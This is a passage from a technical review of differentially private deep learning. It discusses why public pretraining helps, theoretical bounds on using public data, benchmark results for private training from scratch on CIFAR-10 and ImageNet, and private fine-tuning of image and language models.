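| Gain from pretraining | 3.73 | 38.94 | |

Their explanation is that training has two phases. A network's loss surface contains many basins of different depths, each roughly convex inside. Training first settles into a basin and then descends to its bottom. Near the random starting weights, the gradient points towards a good basin but is small, so privacy noise can easily push the weights into a worse one. Descending within a basin is easier and can be done with private data.

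A known result on selection gives some reason to think that choosing a basin of the loss function is the hard part under privacy. Suppose someone has d coins and wants to find the k most likely to land heads. Without privacy, the number of flips needed per coin grows as log d, whatever k is. With differential privacy, it is at least of order √k · log d. In earlier work, Ganesh and two co-authors built a loss function with one basin for each coin, so that finding the best basin means solving the selection problem.

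#### The constructed task

Ganesh and colleagues then construct a task that can be solved by pretraining on a small public dataset and fine-tuning on a larger private one, but not by using either dataset alone. The model has two blocks of weights, the first with p⁴ weights and the second with p, where p is a whole number that sets the size of the task. In each block, the goal is to estimate the average of the data. The second block affects the loss only when the first block lies in the right region, which represents the basin. Inside that region, the second block's loss is multiplied by p.

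Suppose there are p public examples and p² private ones, with ε = 1. Without privacy, estimating an average from n examples has a squared error of order 1/n, regardless of the number of weights. With privacy, the squared error is of order (number of weights)/(ε²n²) + 1/n. For p = 100, the model has 100 million weights in the first block and 100 in the second, and the errors are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

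| Data used | Error in first block | Error in second block, multiplied by p |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 private examples | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 public examples | 0.01 | 1 |

So the private data alone can't fit the first block, which has too many weights, and the public data alone can't fit the second, because 100 examples are too few. Ganesh and colleagues prove that this holds for every algorithm that uses only one of the two datasets, not just gradient descent. But one gradient step on the public data brings the first block into the basin without changing the second, whose gradient is still zero there. DP-SGD on the private data then fits the second block. The data for that block are on a very small scale, so the private steps hardly change the first. The final error is of order 1/p, or 0.01.

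A second theorem covers public data from a different distribution than the sensitive data. These public examples contain no information about the second block, so no amount of them is enough alone, but they still lead to the right basin. This setting is closer to practice, where developers pretrain on large general datasets that differ from the sensitive one.

"Necessary" is a strong word for these theorems, because Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that p⁵ private examples would solve the first task without public data. For p = 100, that is ten billion private examples, compared with ten thousand when 100 public examples are available. Public data therefore replace a vast amount of private data, but only on a task designed for the purpose. The proof also depends less on basins than the explanation does. Ganesh and colleagues obtain the same separation for a convex quadratic loss, which has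 a single basin, if the weights must stay within a bounded region. The proof requires one part of the problem to have too many dimensions for the private data and another to need more examples than the public data contain.

#### Tests on real networks

The evidence for basins in real networks is experimental. Ganesh and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 public and 58,000 private images. They allowed 200 passes through the public images and varied how many came before the private training rather than after it. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, although the gain levelled off after about 100. The same held with 20,000 images from another dataset, CINIC-10. These results fit the two-phase account, but they could also arise because long training on a few public images at the end erases some of what the model learned from the private ones.

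A test without public data avoids that problem. Ganesh and colleagues reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass through the private data, keeping the total ε the same. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1 the difference was 0.4 points, about the size of the measurement error. Earlier work on convex problems had instead found it better to reduce the noise late. The direction of the result therefore supports the account, though the effect is small.

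They also trained three speech recognition models on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. They trained the first on all the data without privacy and the second with DP-SGD from random weights. They pretrained the third on 10% of the data, treated as public, then fine-tuned it privately on the rest. On a slice of the loss surface through all three, the pretrained model lay in the same basin as the non-private one, and a region of higher loss separated both from the model trained privately from scratch. Such regions often separate networks trained from different random weights even without privacy noise, so the separation alone does not show that noise led the private model to a worse basin.

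### Curvature before and after pretraining

Bu and colleagues explain the benefit of pretraining without any choice of basin. Their formula for the progress of one step, which the previous section introduced, contains a penalty for noise that grows with tr(H), the total curvature of the loss surface. With the best possible learning rate, the expected drop in loss per processed example becomes

½ · ‖G‖⁴ / [ B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²·tr(H)/(B·c²) ].

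Here G is the true gradient, B the batch size, Σ the spread of gradients between examples, σ the noise multiplier and c the average clipping factor. The expression for ordinary training is the same but lacks the last term in the bracket, which Bu and colleagues call the decelerator. A larger batch shrinks the decelerator but increases the first term, so enlarging the batch cannot remove the slowdown.

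When ViT-Base, an image model with 86 million weights, was trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, tr(H) rose to a high value within about five passes through the data and stayed there until about the fortieth. During fine-tuning, it fell quickly. The same noise therefore does much more damage early in training than after pretraining, and pretraining on public data can get the model past the stage when noise is most harmful.

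Both accounts imply that training should start with the public data, but they differ on how noise affects early training. If noise mainly slows progress, more private data or computation could make up for it, but if it moves the weights into a bad basin, later training may never get them out. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit either account.

Bu and colleagues also derive how to combine public and private gradients in a single step. In their approximation, which assumes that both gradients have the same average, the best weight on the public gradient is always strictly between zero and one and rises with the noise, so both kinds of data always help. For a large training run, they chose a simpler schedule, training only on public data until accuracy on held-out public data stopped improving, and only on private data after that.

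#### The ImageNet experiment

They tested the schedule on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The public data were the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, on which ViT-Base trained without labels. The private data were a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k with 11 million images in about 11,000 classes, so about 10% of all the data were public. In the private phase, they first trained only the last layer and then all the weights. The model reached 41.5% accuracy on the private task at ε = 8 and 39.8% at ε = 2, compared with about 47% for the best non-private models.

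When Bu and colleagues adapted the model to CIFAR-100 with ten labelled images per class, accuracy was 47.3% after the public phase alone and 65.3% after the private phase at ε = 8. Part of that gain may come from the labels used in the private phase but not in the public one. The gain shrank to 0.1 percentage points, from 82.7% to 82.8%, when they fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-100 with DP at ε = 2. A model that had learned from the same 11 million images without DP scored 89.2%.

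The experiment shows that using a tenth of the dataset as public data can make private training on the rest worthwhile. This case is favourable because both parts come from ImageNet, so they differ less than, for example, web photographs and medical scans.

### How few public examples are enough

Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, study how much public data a private learner needs to classify examples using a fixed family of rules. One simple family is thresholds, which label a number positive if it is above some cut-off. A good cut-off is easy to find without privacy, but if it can be any real number, a differentially private learner with no public data cannot find one, however many private examples it has.

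A few public examples remove the obstacle, even without labels. For instance, 100 distinct public numbers divide the number line into 101 intervals. All cut-offs within an interval label the public numbers identically, so the learner can keep one candidate from each. It then makes a randomised choice among them that favours candidates with few errors on the private data.

The same method works for any family of rules with a finite VC dimension v, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. To come within α of the best rule's error rate, the learner needs about v/α public examples and v/α² private ones. Without the private data, it would need about v/α² labelled public examples. For thresholds, which have v = 1, and an α of 1%, using private data reduces the number of public examples needed from roughly 10,000 to 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

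Alon and colleagues also prove that thresholds need at least on the order of 1/α public examples, with or without labels. Suppose a learner could manage with m public examples, far fewer than 1/α. Someone with only private data could then run it as follows:

1. Mix the real private examples with dummy examples that have random labels, so that only one in 100m is real.
2. Make up m more dummy examples and present them as the public data. In a true sample of m from the mixture, all would be dummies about 99% of the time, so the learner can hardly notice the difference.
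3. Run the learner. Its excess error on the mixture is at most α. No rule can do better than chance on the dummies, so the whole excess comes from the real examples. These are one part in 100m of the mixture, so the error on them is at most 100mα.

If m is below 1/(2,000α), the procedure's error on the real examples is below 5% without using any public data. But no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds that accurately, so no such learner exists.

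### When a trivial strategy is optimal

Thresholds are a case where a little public data turns an impossible problem into an easy one. For convex optimisation, the setting closest to DP-SGD, the worst case is much less encouraging. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, and Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, prove that the best achievable error on new data, for ε up to about 1, is of order

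min{ 1/√m, 1/√n + √d/(εn) },

apart from logarithms. Here m is the number of labelled public examples, n the number of public and private examples together and d the number of weights. The public and private examples come from the same distribution.

Two trivial strategies achieve this. The first term is the error of training on the public data alone, and the second is the error of treating all the data as private. In the worst case, no cleverer way to combine the data improves on the better strategy by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The table shows which strategy has the lower error with a million examples in total and ε = 1.

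| Weights | Error if all data count as private | Public examples at which ignoring the private data does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 250,000 |
| 100 million | 0.011 | 8,300 |
| 1 billion | 0.033 | 940 |

With a billion weights and 10,000 public examples, the other 990,000 examples are nearly worthless in the worst case.

Unlabelled public data can reduce the dimension of the private learning problem, although the labels must still come from the private data. For linear models, Ullah and colleagues project the private records onto the space that the public records span, which has at most as many dimensions as there are public records, and run a private algorithm there. With about εn unlabelled public records and n private ones, the error is of order 1/√n + 1/√(εn), regardless of the number of weights. At ε = 1, this is the same order as without privacy. More public records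 cannot improve this order, and substantially fewer make it worse.

Labelled public data are still at least as useful as unlabelled data, since a developer with εn labelled public examples could ignore the private data and reach an error of 1/√(εn). The gain over private training alone also depends on keeping the weights in a bounded region. Without that limit, linear models can reach the same rate with no public data. Ullah and colleagues extend the result to neural networks with a limit on the size of their weights. Their algorithm for these networks must choose from an enormous list of candidates, so it proves what is possible but is not a practical way to train.

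### Why experiments can beat the worst case

The worst-case bounds apply to the hardest data distributions, which in these proofs spread the useful information over all d dimensions. On easier problems, combining public and private data can do much better than either trivial strategy. Ganesh and colleagues proved this for a constructed task, and the convex version of that task shows that the result does not contradict the bounds. Real tasks seem to be easier, at least after pretraining. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, 100 directions were enough for nearly everything it learned.

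The bounds also ignore constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice. Lowy and colleagues show this for estimating an average. Their method gives each private record less weight than each public one, so one private record can change the result less and the noise can be smaller. In an example with 10,000 records, 80 of them public, and 100 features, the squared error is about half that of the better trivial strategy, an improvement the bounds don't reflect. Their training algorithm applies the same weighting to gradients, and a later section covers such methods.

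Public pretraining also usually falls outside the setting of these theorems. The public dataset is often far larger than the private one and comes from a different distribution. If the distributions were the same, the theorems would imply that it is better to ignore the private data. When they differ, a model trained only on public data may lack information found in the private data, such as the labels of a new task, but it may already have learned features that both datasets share. In that case, the model has less to learn from the private data, and fewer of the directions that the noise disturbs are important.

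A convex loss has no separate basins, so a good start can only shorten the route to the solution. This can still reduce the error. In Li and colleagues' bound, the error is proportional to the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, so a start ten times closer gives a tenth of the error. For a neural network, whose loss is not convex, a good start might also determine which solution training can reach.

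None of these results predicts how much accuracy a particular public dataset will restore. Lowy and colleagues leave open which property of a problem lets public data beat the trivial strategies, and what happens in general when the public data come from a different distribution from the private data.

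## Experiments without public data

Theory does not predict how much accuracy a neural network loses to differential privacy when it starts from random weights and trains only on sensitive data, so researchers have to measure it, and most use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither dataset is especially sensitive, but Mokhtari and colleagues recommend keeping both as tests of training from scratch because their popularity makes it easy to compare private with non-private training. A later section covers language models that companies have trained privately from scratch.

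On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy, and a good ordinary network exceeds 95%. Early private networks were about halfway between. The published results that Tramèr and Boneh (2020) collected in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* ranged from 44.3% at ε = 6.78 to 66.2% at ε = 7.53. The network that reached 66.2% used a bounded activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) explain in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* that this helps because DP-SGD tends to make the values inside a network grow very large, and clipping the resulting gradients loses information.

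### Hand-designed features

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a private network should learn its own visual features. An ordinary network learns features such as detectors for edges and textures, and under DP it has to learn them from noisy gradients. They replaced the learned features with those of a ScatterNet, a fixed series of filters that mathematicians designed without using the training data. The filters are wavelets, short wave patterns that respond to detail of a certain size and orientation. The ScatterNet applies them at eight angles, then applies them again to the results, and its output changes little when the image shifts or rotates slightly. It turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 features. Since it processes each image separately by a fixed formula, it uses none of the privacy budget.

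A linear classifier trained with DP-SGD on these features reached 67.0% at ε = 3, and a small neural network on the same features reached 69.3%. The previous best accuracy was 66.2% at ε = 7.53, which the linear classifier matched at ε = 2.6. This reduction in ε lowers the factor by which one training example can change the probability of an outcome from about 1,900 to about 13.

Tramèr and Boneh showed that the linear ScatterNet classifier's advantage doesn't come from having fewer weights and therefore receiving a shorter noise vector. When they shrank the competing network to a size similar to the classifier's, about 155,000 weights, the network's accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier was more accurate even though it had more weights than the network.

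Training with and without noise at two learning rates gave a better explanation. At the high rate, all the models learned quickly without noise and did very badly with it. At the low rate, noise made little difference, but only the models with ScatterNet features learned quickly. DP-SGD needs a low rate, about a tenth of the rate that works best without noise, and the privacy budget limits the number of steps. A task that a model can learn in a few small steps therefore suits DP, and good features turn image classification into such a task.

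Fixed features also limit accuracy. The linear classifier reaches only about 71% even without privacy, so a network that learns its own features must outperform it given enough data or a weak enough privacy guarantee. To find out how much data this takes, Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images from another collection, labelled by a model. At ε = 3, the learned network needed about ten times as many private images as CIFAR-10 contains to outperform the ScatterNet, more than most hospitals, for example, could collect.

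This estimate applied to the networks and training methods of 2020. Two years later, a better-trained network reached 70.7% accuracy at ε = 3 on the original 50,000 images, slightly more than the best ScatterNet model.

### Repairing standard networks

That network came from De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. They took a standard 40-layer Wide-ResNet and changed how they trained it, although many researchers had concluded that large networks were unsuitable for DP because the noise vector grows with the size of the network. They set aside 5,000 training images to measure accuracy and trained on the rest at ε = 8, tuning the learning rate and the noise after each change.

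| Change, added to those above it | Validation accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (no batch normalisation, batches of 256) | 50.8% | |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered versions of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.7% | 1.3 |

The largest gain comes from replacing batch normalisation, which deep image networks usually rely on but which is incompatible with DP-SGD. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance over the whole batch. Each image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits the influence of a single image. Deep networks train poorly without a substitute, such as group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within a single image, over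 groups of the network's channels, so that no image affects another's gradient.

Larger batches help by lowering the noise-batch ratio. Weight standardisation rescales the incoming weights of each unit in a convolutional layer. In ordinary training it works well with group normalisation, especially with large batches. Its gain here is about the size of the variation between runs.

The fourth change is data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the images. This is standard practice, but accuracy fell when De and colleagues used one random copy per image. They suspect that the random changes make the gradients vary more, so training needs more steps. To reduce this variation, they used 16 copies of each image, averaged the copies' gradients and clipped the average. Clipping each copy's gradient separately would have let one image contribute 16 times to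 the sum. Because they clipped the average, one image can still change the sum by at most the clipping norm, so the extra copies take more computing time but don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

The last change replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights from many steps, which smooths out some of the noise. This also adds no privacy loss, because the privacy accounting for DP-SGD already covers publishing the weights after every step.

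The size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were made, so the table is not a reliable ranking of them. Still, replacing batch normalisation accounted for more than half of the total improvement. Little of the remaining loss was due to overfitting. The final network classified 81.5% of its training images correctly, less than two percentage points above its accuracy on new images, so it had not learned even the training data well. Dropout and weight decay, two common remedies for overfitting, made the results worse.

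With still larger batches and 32 copies per image, the network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test set at ε = 8. Others soon got similar results with different designs. De and colleagues report that their changes gave 82.5% when another group added them to a network with an extra normalisation layer.

Under strict privacy (ε = 1), however, De and colleagues' best result was 56.8%, below the ScatterNet's 60.3%. The best network size also depended on the privacy budget. A 16-layer network did slightly better than the 40-layer one at ε = 1, but the 40-layer network was better at every larger ε they tried.

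These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of private training, because De and colleagues, like Tramèr and Boneh, tuned their settings by training many times on the same data and did not count those runs against the privacy budget. ScatterNets depend less on such tuning. At ε = 3, Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifier reached 59.5% with the worst settings they tried, slightly above the 59.2% that their learned network reached with its best settings.

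### Pretraining on images of nothing

ScatterNets give a private model useful features without using any of the privacy budget, but they cannot adapt those features to the data. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) obtained adaptable features by pretraining a network on synthetic images from random processes, mainly an untrained image generator with random weights. The images show abstract shapes and textures. They are made without any photographs, so the pretraining cannot violate anyone's privacy.

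Their method has three phases:

1. Train the network on the synthetic images, without labels or noise, to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image.
2. Freeze these features and train a linear classifier on the private images with DP-SGD, using a small part of the privacy budget.
3. Train all the weights with DP-SGD, using the rest of the budget.

The second phase trains only the last layer, which still has random weights after pretraining. Training the whole network at once would add noise to all the weights, which may spoil the features before the classifier has learned to use them. Skipping this phase lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 69.0% at ε = 1, but by less than a percentage point at ε = 8. Stopping after this phase also limits accuracy. A linear classifier on the frozen features reached 57.1% at ε = 0.1, about the accuracy De and colleagues reached at ε = 1, but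 only 74% without noise.

The table compares the best CIFAR-10 results from these three studies. All of them protect both the images and their labels.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 60.3% | 67.2% | – | – |
| De and colleagues | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | 72.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 85.3% |

The synthetic images help private training far more than ordinary training. Compared with random starting weights, the pretrained weights raised accuracy by 2.7 points without noise and by 12.5 points with the noise for ε = 1. Ganesh and colleagues found the same pattern with public text, but here the pretraining used no real data. Tang and colleagues also observed that the noise slowed training by a similar amount from either starting point, so the pretrained network seems to have kept its early lead. A head start explains this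 more easily than a better loss basin does, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

The method is also slightly more accurate than an earlier one that used a small amount of real public data. The earlier method treated 4% of CIFAR-10's training images as public and reached 75.1% at ε = 2, about two points lower. Methods that use large collections of public photographs do much better than either, as the next section shows.

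Tang and colleagues' results also show roughly how much of the remaining loss comes from noise. The 16-layer network of De and colleagues reaches 79.5% at ε = 8, 88.9% with clipping but no noise, and over 94% in ordinary training. Noise therefore accounts for about 9 of the roughly 15 points lost, and clipping and the other changes to ordinary training account for the rest.

CIFAR-10 may make the problem look closer to solved than it is. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. At ε = 8, Tang and colleagues reached 55.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 44.2% for DP-SGD from random weights and 71.7% for their own method without noise. Noise therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points, compared with about 6 on CIFAR-10. They reused their CIFAR-10 settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

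### ImageNet

Private training from scratch is much less successful on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One of the first attempts reached 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2. De and colleagues raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8, using a 50-layer network and most of the changes that had worked on CIFAR-10, though they could try only a few settings. Sander and colleagues then reached 39.2%, partly by using small runs to find good settings before the full run, which took four days on 32 A100 chips.

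Tang and colleagues reached 39.39% accuracy, also at ε = 8, with a single A100. They took a network that others had pretrained on images drawn by small computer programs, and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet, using the network's features. This gave about 33% at first. Using features from several layers instead of only the last, and centring them around a privately estimated mean, raised accuracy to 39.39%. At ε = 1 the method reached 26.5%.

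In *Position*, a later-updated critique of the field, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) give 39.39% as the best private accuracy without real public data. They compare it with at least 86.7% for the best non-private model trained only on ImageNet, and describe the difference as an "almost 6×" increase in the error rate. The error rates are 60.6% and 13.3%, so the factor is about 4.6. The two models are also very different. The privacy gap for a single model would be smaller, since an ordinary 50-layer network does not reach 86.7% even without privacy.

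### Results since 2024

Newer work has mostly changed the optimiser, the rule that turns noisy gradients into updates. *DiSK* (2024) combines gradients from successive steps with a simplified Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Added to De and colleagues' method, it reached 36.9% on ImageNet at ε = 8. The paper calls this a new record, although Sander and colleagues had already reported 39.2%. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) also reports higher ImageNet accuracy than De and colleagues, whose result was below 39.39%.

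*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) tests DP-Muon, an optimiser that reshapes each update to be about equally strong in all its main directions. DP-Muon reached 27.3% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, against 24.6% for DP-SGD and 18.6% for a private version of Adam under identical conditions. However, De and colleagues had reached 32.4% four years earlier with plain DP-SGD and the same type of network, so DP-Muon's 2.7-point lead over DP-SGD may shrink when the baseline is better tuned.

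*DP-KFC* (2026) uses synthetic random noise in place of public images to work out how to rescale the gradients during private training. Other methods use public data for this step.

Small reported gains in accuracy need careful checking. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 methods, each reported to give the best results. They reproduced all 11 results under the original conditions, but only 7 methods kept their full improvement with other datasets or networks. Private training is unusually prone to this problem because the added noise makes results vary more between runs, so a single lucky run can look like progress. They estimate that private training is also 10 to 30 times slower per pass through the data than ordinary training, which discourages repeat runs.

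Mokhtari and colleagues set up a public leaderboard to track such claims, but it does not show the latest results. Its best entries without public data are still De and colleagues' 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on ImageNet. It also lists results on medical images, which a later section covers. New entries start as unverified. According to the leaderboard's *FAQ*, a private result can be wrong even when the accuracy is real, since a bug in the privacy proof would invalidate the stated ε.

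### Protecting the images but not the labels

A result from July 2026 shows why both the privacy guarantee and its proof need checking. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for De and colleagues' 40-layer network trained with DP-SGD. At ε = 8 it reports 88.6%, less than four points below its own model without privacy.

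DP-SGD protects the whole record, including the image and its label, whereas Rao and colleagues aim to protect only the image and treat the label as public. For chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses, their guarantee would cover a patient's X-ray but not the diagnosis. They argue that this is enough when the labels are already known from another source, such as a public registry, but in many medical datasets the diagnosis is the most sensitive part.

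It is fairer to compare Rao and colleagues' method with an earlier one that also leaves the labels public and uses the same network. At ε = 4, the earlier method reached 78.4% accuracy, and Rao and colleagues report 88.2%. They also compare their method with methods that protect the labels, but they omit Tang and colleagues' result of 72.3% at ε = 1. Including it reduces their lead from about 27 points to 11.

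Rao and colleagues add randomness to the classifier's output, whereas DP-SGD adds it to the gradients. For each training image, the classifier produces a list of class probabilities. Rao and colleagues replace this list with a random one drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists, which depends on the original probabilities. They then compute the loss and gradients from the random list, without clipping or further noise. On CIFAR-10, the method randomizes ten numbers per image, instead of one number for every weight in the network.

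The proof appears to have a gap here. Rao and colleagues argue that computing the gradients is post-processing, and so reveals nothing more, because it uses only the randomised probabilities. But the gradient for a weight also depends on the signal that passes through that weight, which in the first layer is the training image itself. Each update therefore uses the raw images a second time, with no limit on what it reveals about them. Rao and colleagues also mention using batch normalisation, which lets one image affect the outputs for others in its batch, but their proof covers only an image's effect on its own output.

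Unless someone repairs the proof, the 82.96% should not count as a result at ε = 1, even for the images alone. Clipping the gradients and adding noise would close the first gap but bring back the drawbacks of DP-SGD.

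## Experiments with public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning

Without real public data, the best private accuracy on ImageNet is about 39% at ε = 8. A network pretrained on billions of web images has reached 86.8% at ε = 1, and privately fine-tuned language models have come within a few points of those fine-tuned without privacy. It is less clear how much these models learned from the private data, because the public data in these experiments often closely resemble it.

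### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a dataset to play the part of the sensitive data and a larger one to serve as public data. Remove from the public data any copies of the private examples.
2. Train a network on the public data without clipping or noise, or download one that someone else has trained.
3. Choose which weights to train privately. A classifier usually needs a new last layer, because the private task has different classes. The other layers can stay frozen or train along with it.
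4. Train those weights with DP-SGD up to a chosen ε and measure accuracy on examples held out from training.

Three comparisons help interpret the result. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network without DP shows how much DP lowers accuracy. Training privately from random weights shows how much the public data added, and using the pretrained model zero-shot shows how much the private data added.

Removing copies of private images from the public data matters because DP-SGD can't protect an image that the network has already trained on without added noise. De and colleagues first used a public collection from which they had removed copies of ImageNet's test images but not its training images. When they removed the training images too and repeated the experiments, several results improved. They think this was because the cleaning also removed low-quality images.

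### Images

Abadi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2016, with CIFAR-100 as public data and CIFAR-10 as private data. Their network had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by fully connected layers, which combine these patterns into a classification. After public pretraining, they froze the convolutional layers and trained fully connected layers with DP-SGD. Accuracy was 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8. Without privacy, accuracy was about 80% with the same layers frozen and 86% with all layers trained on CIFAR-10. Freezing the convolutional layers therefore lowered accuracy by about six points, and privacy lowered it by about another seven at ε = 8.

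De and colleagues used a much stronger network and more public data. They pretrained a 28-layer network on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, then fine-tuned all its layers privately on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 56.8% for their best network without public data.

On CIFAR-100, the best choice of layers to fine-tune depended on the privacy budget. At ε = 1, training only the last layer gave 70.3% accuracy, and training all layers gave 67.4%. At ε = 8, training all layers was better, with 81.8% against 77.6%. Under the stricter budget, the noise from training the other layers presumably lowered accuracy more than adapting their features raised it.

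For ImageNet, researchers needed a larger public dataset. One group had pretrained on Places-365, which has 1.8 million photographs of scenes, and reached 47.8% accuracy at ε = 10. De and colleagues instead pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of labelled web images. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, then pretrained a larger network, with 947 million weights, on the 4-billion-image version of JFT.

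| Study | Public data | Private data | Layers trained privately | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | – | 73% | 80% |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | All | 94.8% | 96.6% | – |
| De and colleagues | JFT | ImageNet | Last | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Berrada and colleagues | JFT | ImageNet | Last | 86.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
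| Berrada and colleagues | JFT | Places-365 | All | – | 58.2% | 60.8% |

At ε = 1, the ImageNet accuracy of Berrada and colleagues is almost ten points higher than the 77% that ResNet-50, a widely used network, reaches when trained on ImageNet without privacy. However, DP-SGD trained only a linear classifier, using features that the pretrained network had computed once for each photograph. Training a linear classifier is a convex problem, for which the theory is much more favourable than for a whole network. It also takes little compute, so they could use batches of 262,144 images, about a fifth of the dataset. At ε = 1, they trained for 750 steps with a noise multiplier of 24.18, which gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.00009.

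Berrada and colleagues found that training the last layer alone was enough only when they pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On their other datasets, including the chest X-rays covered in a later section, training all the layers worked much better. They suspect that JFT and ImageNet differ less than their other pairs of datasets do.

On Places-365, using a much larger public dataset improved accuracy only slightly. A network pretrained on 14 million images from ImageNet-21k reached 56.6% accuracy at ε = 8. Pretraining the same type of network on JFT, which has nearly 300 times as many images, added 1.6 points, and the JFT images also had a higher resolution. Still, in all of De and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a stronger pretrained model gave higher accuracy after private fine-tuning.

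### Text

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) privately fine-tuned all the weights of large language models. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) instead froze the pretrained weights and privately trained small added modules called adapters.

Both tested RoBERTa, a model pretrained on web text, on four classification tasks with about 60,000 to 400,000 examples. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. The table gives accuracy for the larger version of RoBERTa, which has 355 million weights.

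| Training | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, ε = 3 (Li, Tramèr and colleagues) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| All weights, ε = 8 (Li, Tramèr and colleagues) | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Adapters, ε = 6.7 (Yu and colleagues) | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| All weights, no privacy | 90.2% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The budgets in the second and third rows are closer than they look, because the ε of 8 comes from an older accountant. A tighter one gives a value between 6.7 and 7.2, depending on the task. At these budgets, private fine-tuning lowers accuracy by one to five points.

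Li, Tramèr and colleagues attribute their results partly to unusual training settings. Developers normally fine-tune language models with small batches and a low learning rate. With a fixed number of passes through the data, these settings did considerably worse under DP than large batches with a high learning rate. The best clipping norm was so small that clipping shortened almost every gradient. The researchers chose the settings on the table-to-text task E2E and reused them on the other tasks, which avoided using those tasks' privacy budgets to search for good settings.

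They also recast classification as filling in a blank. They appended "It is" and a blank to each film review, and compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to "awesome" and "terrible" as the missing word. RoBERTa had learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so it didn't need the usual new layer, which starts with random weights and must be learned from noisy gradients. At ε = 3, the change raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2 from 86.1% to 91.9%. It made almost no difference on MNLI and QQP, which have several times as many examples to learn a new layer from.

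In a harder test, Li, Tramèr and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT, a conversational model, on about 130,000 dialogue entries. Perplexity was 17.6 at ε = 3 and 16.8 at ε = 8, compared with 14.3 without privacy. Human raters gave the private model's replies an average score of 3.09 at ε = 8 and the non-private model's 3.26, a difference within the margin of error. Human-written replies scored 3.74.

Experiments of this size also required a way to save memory. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient, but for the smallest GPT-2, storing the gradients of ten examples takes about 1.5 gigabytes for the embedding layer alone. Li, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ghost clipping, which computes the lengths without storing these gradients. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two matrices that ordinary training already computes, and a formula gives the length of the product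 without forming it. The lengths determine how much to shrink each example's contribution. The program then runs the gradient computation again with each example's loss scaled by that amount, which yields the sum of the clipped gradients. Ghost clipping uses almost no more memory than ordinary training but requires this second pass for each batch.

### What adapters change

Yu and colleagues tried several kinds of adapter, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) worked best for the larger RoBERTa. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and replaces it with W + LR, where L is a tall, narrow matrix and R is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 16, L is 1,000 by 16 and R is 16 by 1,000, so only 32,000 weights need training. LR starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.

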